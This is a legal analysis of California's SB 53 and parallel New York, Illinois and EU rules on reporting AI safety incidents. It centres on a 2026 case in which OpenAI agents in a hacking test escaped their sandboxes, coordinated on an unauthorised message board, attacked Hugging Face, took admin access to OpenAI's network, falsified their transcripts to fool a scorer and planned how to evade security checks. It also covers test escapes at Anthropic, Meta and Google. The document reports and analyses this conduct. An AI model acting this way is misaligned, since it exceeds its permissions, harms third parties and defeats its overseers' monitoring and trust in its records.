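The criticism is persuasive because some of the protection depends on what the act requires developers to do. Since the September amendments, developers have had to report stolen weights only if the theft hurts someone, so an employee who reveals a hidden but so far harmless theft does not reveal a breach of the reporting rule. To be protected, the employee must instead have reasonable cause to believe that the theft shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That may be easy to show if the thief has talked about building a bioweapon, but it is much harder if nobody knows who took the weights.

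Section 1102.5 still protects employees who report violations of any law, whether or not they work on safety, and SB 53 prohibits developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making disclosures under that section. These protections help when a developer fails to make a required report, but not when an employee wants to warn the state about something dangerous but legal. The September amendments moved several kinds of event into the latter category.

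From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This will give some evidence of how much employees use these channels.

### Complaints about compliance before the lawsuit

The first prominent accusation under SB 53, made in February 2026, concerned safety commitments rather than incident reporting. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category under its Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying risks, according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law because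 SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding.

OpenAI disputed the claim, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI for the penalty because only the Attorney General can do that. The Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case over the release.

The dispute shows that outsiders can sometimes check whether a developer is following its framework by comparing a published promise with a public release. They have no similar comparison to make when a developer fails to report an incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's remark at the August 2026 hearing that compliance was unclear reflected how little the state knew. It is not evidence that a particular company had broken the law.

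### The Attorney General sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, about two months after his office said it was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta had subpoenaed the company on 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). On the same day, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

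In the suit, California Attorney General Bonta claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. On the first claim, he alleges that the company told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards, broke its internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something a whole community shares, such as clean water, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone whose computers are connected to the internet.

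Bonta's complaint states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta described these as "80 known incidents". The complaint's introduction does not describe each one, and they may range from brief escapes to serious attacks. They are not necessarily critical safety incidents, since a loss of control that injures nobody is usually not reportable.

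The state says it still does not have the full list. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (also reported in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is accurate, the state has had trouble getting details that a developer does not want to give, even through a formal investigation.

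Bonta wants the court to stop the alleged nuisance and prohibit the unlawful practices. He also wants OpenAI to give up or return money it gained from those practices and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Barmann calls the financial claim "monetary damages", but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties and equitable relief.

The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Headwaters Wire reports that the $2,500 would apply separately to each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court held both defendants liable for 80 losses of control, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents allegedly took in the attack on Hugging Face, the total would be about $88 million. Both calculations are only illustrations.

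OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. According to EconoTimes, he also said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

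### Why the suit relies on older laws

The complaint's first page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision but not SB 53, and the introduction doesn't mention the act either. If Bonta were seeking SB 53's penalty for an unreported incident, the first page would probably cite the act. News accounts of the relief he wants also don't mention that penalty.

This is consistent with the state's position, which Pho reported in September, that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, but it does not show that OpenAI met its reporting duty. The state's position covers only that attack, and the public does not know enough about the other losses of control to say whether OpenAI had to report any of them.

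If Bonta could prove that OpenAI violated SB 53, he could still argue in this case that the violation was an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Some of his accusations are close to what SB 53 prohibits. For example, according to Headwaters Wire, the complaint alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. Under SB 53, a large developer that does not follow its own framework can owe a penalty of up to $1 million.

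The older laws are probably easier to use here. To win a penalty under SB 53 for broken promises about monitoring, Bonta would have to show that the promises were part of the framework the act requires. He might also have to prove that the experimental models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the state may not know whether they did, though OpenAI does. The Unfair Competition Law requires neither showing, and it allows a court to order a company to change how it tests its models, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine.

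## Why was the attack on Hugging Face not reportable?

The attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so it fell outside the three kinds of critical safety incident that require harm. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, is harder to rule out. Cal OES has not publicly explained why it thinks the attack was not of this kind.

### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself, had broken into its systems. The company detected and stopped the intrusion without outside help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, as Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

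OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with its usual safeguards reduced. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, which are roughly orders to break a piece of software in a specified way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They got out of their isolated test environments, set up a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and searched other companies' systems for information about the test.

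Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary with the same title, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

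The main dates, mostly from OpenAI's account, are:

- **Late May:** an OpenAI team notices an agent leaving messages for others, and some unauthorised internet access.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service. It makes repairs and resumes testing.
- **9–13 July:** agents carry out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, by Hugging Face's count, which the California Assembly quotes.
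- **13–19 July:** agents turn back to OpenAI's own network and gain administrator access to a research cluster.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the breach.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's security monitoring flags unusual activity.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI says that it found the agents through its own monitoring and then notified Hugging Face. That is hard to reconcile with the Attorney General's later complaint, which alleges that the company learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. The difference could matter in a dispute over the reporting deadline.

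### Cal OES's answer, and the reasons it did not give

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold". The CalMatters transcript contains no further explanation. Snow was referring to an earlier complaint by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly privacy committee, that the bill left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about cyberattacks.

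It is unclear which threshold Snow meant. In response, Bauer-Kahan listed the tests as computing power, spending, injury or death to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. Snow did not correct the list, although SB 53 has no spending test and some of its clauses require only one injury. He probably meant the amount of harm, because Bauer-Kahan had been criticising that. But he could have meant the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later blamed that threshold for keeping the incident outside regulation. If neither OpenAI model passed that threshold, OpenAI had no duty to report, whatever the agents did. The rest of this discussion assumes that at least one did.

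Nobody at the hearing mentioned deception. Members may not have known it could matter, because the California Assembly background paper for the hearing describes reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, would not classify the incident. He said "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings and offered to follow up once the company had finished its investigation.

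Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. Cal OES was already exchanging information with OpenAI, so it may have known more than the public. It has not said whether it reconsidered its position after the reports.

A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the state did not mean SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true whether or not this incident was reportable. Snow's answer was not a formal ruling, and the Attorney General, who enforces the reporting duty, could read the act differently.

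### The three clauses that require harm

The clause on stolen or altered weights applies only if death or bodily injury results. The agents spent several days inside OpenAI's research network and broke into Hugging Face, which stores other developers' models. Even if they had reached a frontier model's weights in either place, that alone would not have met the clause. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the harm as limited monetary loss with no physical injury.

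**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk well, because they carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control. The amount of harm does not fit, because nothing published suggests losses near the $1 billion threshold.

The attack is arguably covered under the more generous reading of this clause, which counts a smaller harm if it came from a risk of a very large one. Hugging Face hosts over a million models (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*), and OpenAI says the agents gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters. An attacker with that access might have tampered with software that many other companies use. But these agents were looking for information about a test. Wijk and colleagues found that one of them realised it could delete or restart Hugging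 Face's machines and decided not to. A court would have to accept both the generous reading and a fairly speculative chain of events, which seems unlikely.

OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the words. Whether it also did so in the legal sense makes no difference here, because SB 53's loss-of-control clause applies only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

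The 2025 amendments to SB 53 directly affected whether the attack was reportable. The 8 July 2025 version would have made a loss of control reportable if it caused financial or property damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under that version, because Hugging Face had to investigate the breach and secure its systems again, and it lost control of some private data.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

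Several accounts of the incident misstate the law by leaving out the deception clause, which requires no injury or damage. KQED wrote that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Booth wrote that an incident counts only if it threatens harm on the scale of a catastrophe, which also leaves out the clauses under which one injury is enough.

Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law at the think tank LawAI, analyzed the deception clause in July and found uncertainty about every element. They noted that public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators published their findings a month later. Neither Cal OES nor OpenAI appears to have published an analysis of the clause. Arguments below without a named source are inferences from the act's wording and the August findings, and no court or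 agency has tested them.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, an agent had falsified part of the record. The examples the investigators found were all small and easy to notice, and looked like trials of a technique. Agents also edited other logs they could reach, but the transcripts did not come from those logs. At least a fifth of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records.

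The agents were trying to pass the test. They had quickly found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check their records and reject answers obtained that way, so they aimed to make the records look honest. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

#### Was the deception "against the frontier developer"?

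OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to deceive the scoring software rather than the company. In every case of transcript tampering that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to trick the scorer. The agents rarely showed interest in hiding from people, and the clearest examples of such hiding were aimed at Hugging Face, such as a malicious code submission with an innocent-looking description. They also wrote out their plans in their reasoning, where OpenAI could read them, which would be odd if they were trying to deceive OpenAI.

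On the other hand, the scorer and the records both belonged to OpenAI. A company can be deceived through its machines, as an employer is when one worker clocks in for another, and the clause does not require that a human be deceived. OpenAI also uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so if the agents had obtained false passes, the company could have misjudged what its models can do. This seems the better argument, although a court might hesitate to call cheating on a test "deception against the developer" when the cheating was not aimed at anyone at the company.

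#### Was it meant "to subvert the controls or monitoring"?

A scorer measures performance, so tricking it is not obviously the same as escaping supervision. But the agents believed this scorer would examine how they had reached their answers, which is a kind of monitoring. The check did not exist, but that may not matter, because the clause seems to depend on the purpose of the deception.

The investigators also found that agents frequently reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, including OpenAI's own. These efforts were mostly aimed at whichever check blocked the next step. This finding fits the clause's wording more closely, and giving false information to a developer's security system would be close to a textbook case. But the clause applies only to a model that "uses" deceptive techniques, so reasoning about them is not enough.

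The investigators could not settle the point because their agreement with OpenAI limited what they examined. Almost all of their evidence dates from 7 to 13 July. The agents' earlier conduct during training was out of scope, and so was the week after 13 July, when the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. If agents hid their activity from OpenAI's security staff, the evidence would most likely be from that week.

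#### Does the exclusion for evaluations apply?

SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its deception clause, and only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. If an agent in a hacking test had shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, the loss-of-control clause would still have applied. Two news outlets described a much broader exclusion. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described all reportable incidents, including injuries and deaths, as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

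Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks and did not plan for an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that it invited the models to get around obstacles by telling them to break into software and removing the safeguards that normally stop them. But telling the models to break into a target program did not invite them to falsify the record of how they did it. The agents seem to have understood this, since Wijk and colleagues saw no case in which an agent concluded that cheating or attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

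The argument for applying the exclusion would be even weaker for the events of May and June. According to OpenAI, agents first set up unauthorised communication during training runs, which are not evaluations. If any of that conduct was deceptive, OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion.

#### Did it demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk"?

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. They argue that the ability to hack without human help makes a model more dangerous, but that most improvements in capability do too. They also argue that a breach with limited losses is far less severe than mass casualties.

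OpenAI, however, called the incident a "warning shot" and said it was evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Such statements deserve some caution. Klonick argues that the lesson of the breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. Lindsay told the August hearing that the conditions behind the incident do not represent how OpenAI normally deploys models. That is a fair point about the risk to ordinary customers, but it is weaker under SB 53 because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own development and use of a model.

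The clause's wording is a bigger problem for the argument that OpenAI had to report. The model must use deceptive techniques "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk, so the deception itself has to demonstrate it. People were alarmed by the hacking and the cooperation among hundreds of agents, and most of that did not depend on deceiving OpenAI. The known deception was mostly small trials, meant for a scorer that was not checking. If only the deception counts, this element is probably not met.

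A court could instead look at the episode as a whole. Agents that can break into a company over several days are dangerous, and more dangerous if they can also falsify the records their developer would use to notice the break-in. On that view, the trials matter even though they achieved nothing themselves, because they produced a working technique that other agents then copied.

The narrower reading follows the text more closely, so Cal OES's conclusion is probably right on the published evidence, though evidence from the week of 13 July could change that. It is a close call that depends on the last element of one clause. Legislators added that element between July and September 2025, and nobody mentioned it at the hearing. Without it, OpenAI would have had difficulty justifying not reporting.

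If the clause did apply, the deadline depends on when OpenAI learned of the deception. If that was 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack, the report was due on 4 August, six days before Snow testified. If it learned of the falsified records only through the outside investigation, whose last visit ended on 16 August, the report was due by 31 August. OpenAI published a detailed blog post on 26 August, but that was not a report to Cal OES. Filing a report would have taken very little extra work, since the form has only four required items.

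### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs of its own tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and disclosed them on 30 July. An outside contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, while Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the organisations' names closely resembled those of the test's fictional targets, and that the models used very basic techniques.

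Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Google confirmed only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. Irregular, a contractor, ran both the Meta and Google tests, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

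None of these incidents appears to have injured anyone or caused losses on the scale of a catastrophe, so the three clauses that require harm do not apply. The case for deception is also much weaker than it is for OpenAI. Guru said that Claude "did not break out of a sandbox", because human error had given it internet access. Guru was not entirely consistent about what the models understood, saying at one point that they believed they were still inside the exercise and at another that Claude realised it was online. But a model that notices an open connection and uses it has not deceived its developer, even if it should have stopped. The published accounts of the Meta and Google incidents do not describe falsified records or any other attempt to mislead the developer.

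Guru said that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. Anthropic would not have had to report what that model did even if somebody had been hurt.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that none of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta incidents triggered California's law, and Snow's testimony implied the same. Google had not yet disclosed its case, which is the least reassuring of the four, since the public learned of the break-ins months later and only because a newspaper asked.

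### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, because it could be triggered in several ways. Wiener wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said this, so his claim needs checking against the bill's text.

Two of SB 1047's four kinds of safety incident fit the facts well. One was a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request. OpenAI's researchers had asked for hacking, but nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Another was a critical failure of the technical or administrative controls on a model, which fairly describes agents leaving an isolated environment and gaining administrator access to their developer's network. Neither kind required injury or deception. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047 also described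 the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", so its supporters had this type of event in mind.

Wiener is probably right, but "would have been covered" is a little too confident, because his claim depends on two conditions. The models involved had to exceed SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and training cost, which OpenAI would have had to confirm. The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", the bill's term for a large-scale disaster. OpenAI could have argued, much as under SB 53, that a breach at one technology company falls far short of a disaster. That argument would have been harder to win under SB 1047, because the test was whether the incident as a whole had increased the risk, whereas the test under SB 53 is what the deception demonstrates. OpenAI's own "warning shot" statement would also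 have counted heavily against it.

SB 1047 would not necessarily have prevented the attack. It would have prohibited some uses of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted uses related exclusively to training or "reasonable evaluation", which is how OpenAI would have described ExploitGym. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the bill's mandatory audits and required preventive measures could have helped. Newsom's office replied that the governor had since signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

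SB 1047 might have made the most difference through its timing. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they had good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI opened its internal security incident on 5 July, after agents had already gained administrator access to one of its services. If that event had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to the Attorney General by 8 July, the day before the 17,600 actions began. OpenAI could have argued that the people handling the problem did not yet know about the message board, and that an overloaded internal service did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm.

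## How do New York, Illinois and the EU differ, and could federal rules replace the duty?

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, but they give developers 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's reporting duty covers many more kinds of event and is the only one of the four that would plausibly apply to a break-in that hurts nobody.

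A federal rule could replace California's duty if Cal OES accepted it as equivalent, or if Congress overrode state law. Neither appears to have happened by early December 2026.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's law in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53.

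The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of incident as California's SB 53, including the condition that stolen weights must lead to death or injury. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and frontier model match too. New York's law therefore has the same uncertainties as SB 53, such as what "loss of control" means.

The 72 hours run from the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one has. It will usually learn those facts before it makes a determination. A developer could argue that the word "or" lets it count from the later determination, but the reasonable-belief test would then serve little purpose.

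Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. That office has some powers that Cal OES lacks:

- It may pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That could include a city, a water district or Cal OES itself.
- It may make rules, and may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. New York could therefore demand follow-up reports without a new statute. It might also try to require reports of lesser incidents, though a developer could object that this rewrites the legislature's definition.
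- It must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed a required disclosure statement, so New York will have the official list that California does not.

New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. That covers almost any model on general sale, but perhaps not an unreleased one that a developer trains and tests elsewhere.

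### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill, SB 315, had passed the Illinois House 110–0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendments to the Senate-approved version.

That version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same four kinds of incident. Its 72-hour reporting period starts only when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which avoids the ambiguity in New York's wording. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and both must review the reports. The bill clearly sets the period at 72 hours, although CSIS groups Illinois with California at 15 days.

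Illinois's incident reporting duty should start with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, because the reporting section sets no later date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting in a sentence that begins with 1 January 2028, but in the bill that date applies to the published safety framework and to the yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires.

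Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states. If so, California's 15-day deadline will matter less from January, since a company that has to send New York and Illinois a report by the third day gains little by waiting to send California a similar one. The deadline will still matter for developers not covered by the other two laws, and for any dispute over whether a report to California was late.

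### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models. Company C, the invented developer whose best model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, has no reporting duty in the three states but would have one in the EU if it sold the model there.

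Article 55 of the act requires a report to the AI Office "without undue delay". The deadlines come from the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a voluntary document that companies can sign and use to show that they comply. CSIS lists four:

- two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted
- five days for a major breach of cybersecurity
- ten days if someone dies
- fifteen days for serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment

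These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days after the resolution. The three American laws allow a developer to amend its report but do not require it to.

The act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, although CSIS describes it as including them. The code adds them. A company that hasn't signed the code could therefore argue that it only has to report a break-in that leads to one of the harms in the act.

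The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Company A, with revenue of $8 billion, the maximum fine would be $240 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

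GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together move American regulation toward something comparable to the AI Act. That may be true of audits and safety frameworks, but it is much less true of incident reporting, because the EU can require a report of a single death or serious violation of rights even if nobody stole a model's weights or lost control of it.

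| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Who reports | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer, for models with a link to the state | Every frontier developer | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the AI Office |
| What triggers a report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | A serious incident, from a death to a major cybersecurity breach |
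| Is harm required? | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Same as California | Same as California | Yes, but a breach or a violation of rights can be enough |
| Deadline | 15 days, plus a 24-hour alert if there is imminent danger to people | 72 hours, plus the same alert | 72 hours, plus the same alert | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Also the harm, chain of events, root cause and response |
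| Follow-up | Optional | Optional, unless the office makes rules | Optional | Regular updates and a final report |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Publication | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | The same from 2028 | The same from 2029 | No duty to publish reports |
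| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### One break-in under four laws

Suppose a developer is testing a new model's hacking skills in an Oregon data centre. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March 2027, staff discover that the model reached the internet two days earlier, broke into the network of a logistics company in Rotterdam and copied its customer records. The clean-up costs the company $2 million. Nobody is hurt, and the model kept complete and accurate logs.

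**California:** not reportable. There is no injury, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the model did not deceive its developer.

The event is not reportable in New York, for the same reasons. The state's law may not apply anyway, because the developer has neither released the model nor run it in New York.

The incident is not reportable in Illinois. The reporting section does not expressly limit reporting to models with a link to the state, but the incident still has to be one of the same four kinds.

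In the EU, the incident is probably reportable if the model is already on sale there, but this is uncertain. The break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company that had signed the code would have until 8 March to report it. A company that hadn't signed would have a better argument for not reporting, though the theft of personal records might count as a violation of fundamental rights.

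The harder problem in the EU is that the model is still being tested. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the developer could rely on this exemption if it has never released the model. The Commission could reply that the code expects companies to manage the risks of these models throughout their lives, including before release. Both arguments would have come up in the Hugging Face incident, which involved an unreleased research model and one already on sale.

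If the intrusion also jolts a conveyor belt and bruises a warehouse worker's arm, the developer has arguably lost control of a frontier model in a way that caused bodily injury. Illinois would then require a report by 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 March, as would New York if its law applied, and California would require one by 18 March. The bruise would make no difference in the EU, where only serious injuries count.

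If the model had instead falsified its logs to hide the break-in from the developer, the developer would have to decide in all three states whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, the same question that the Hugging Face incident raised. The developer would have less time to decide in New York and Illinois, where the deadlines are shorter.

### How a federal rule could stand in for California's

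SB 53 lets developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if Cal OES approves the rule. The full text is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of the reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it. Suppose a federal agency published guidance asking developers to report the same four kinds of incident to it within 72 hours. The process would be:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating the guidance. It may do this only if the guidance sets reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" SB 53's and is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
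2. A developer that wants to use the guidance declares its intent to Cal OES.
3. The developer reports to the federal agency. SB 53 treats it as complying with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates SB 53.
5. If the guidance changes and no longer qualifies, Cal OES must revoke the designation.

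The fourth step can subject a developer to a stricter deadline than if it had never opted in. If it discovers an incident on 10 June and reports it on 15 June, the report is ten days ahead of SB 53's own deadline but two days late under the 72-hour guidance. California's Attorney General could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer. Federal guidance is usually voluntary, but a developer that chose to rely on this guidance would be bound by it under California law. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and the act sets no notice period.

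Cal OES would have considerable discretion in the first step. For example, a federal rule could set a 24-hour deadline but cover only incidents that kill someone. That rule would be stricter on timing but looser on which incidents must be reported, and the act doesn't specify whether to compare the rules point by point or as a whole. A point-by-point comparison seems safer, because under an overall comparison developers could avoid reporting most of the incidents on California's list just because the federal deadline was shorter.

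The federal rule does not have to require developers to report to California. If every developer opted in, Cal OES might receive no incident reports, and its annual report would then have little to cover. The federal agency could choose to share the reports it received, but SB 53 can't require it to.

New York's mechanism is almost the same as California's, but a developer that follows a federal standard must send New York a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to the federal authorities. Illinois does not require copies. It accepts a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits, but complying with that rule then satisfies the whole Illinois act, including the duty to publish a safety framework. The Illinois agency "shall" designate a qualifying federal rule, while the California and New York agencies "may" do so.

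Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, published on 1 September 2026, still described designation as a future step. There was also little to designate. According to CSIS, an executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary scheme to give the federal government access to models before release. That scheme would not qualify on its own, because early access is not incident reporting.

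Congress might not have to act first, because federal regulations and guidance can qualify under SB 53, as well as statutes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already tests models under agreements with the main developers, could in principle publish reporting guidance that Cal OES could consider.

### Could Washington override the duty?

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can do this expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. A court can also find that a federal statute preempts state law by implication, for example because nobody could comply with both.

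President Trump has pressed for preemption but cannot repeal a state law by executive order. According to CSIS, his December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53's reporting duty. Because there is no federal AI statute for SB 53 to conflict with, a lawsuit would need another ground, such as an undue burden on interstate commerce.

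Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning six months earlier. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

It is unclear how much the substitution clauses would protect these laws from federal preemption. Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses make implied preemption less likely because they give state officials a way to reduce overlap with future federal rules. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) expresses less confidence that they remove the risk. Morrison Foerster's argument is sound for implied preemption, since a court has less reason to find a conflict when a developer can satisfy both governments with one report.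 But California's clause has no effect until Cal OES designates a federal standard, and it would not protect the duty from a federal statute that expressly overrode it.

Congress considered at least two proposals of that kind in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft was aimed at state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 53's reporting duty would be an obvious target because it applies only to developers. California might still argue that an accident at a customer's port concerns the use of a model rather than its development.

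In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

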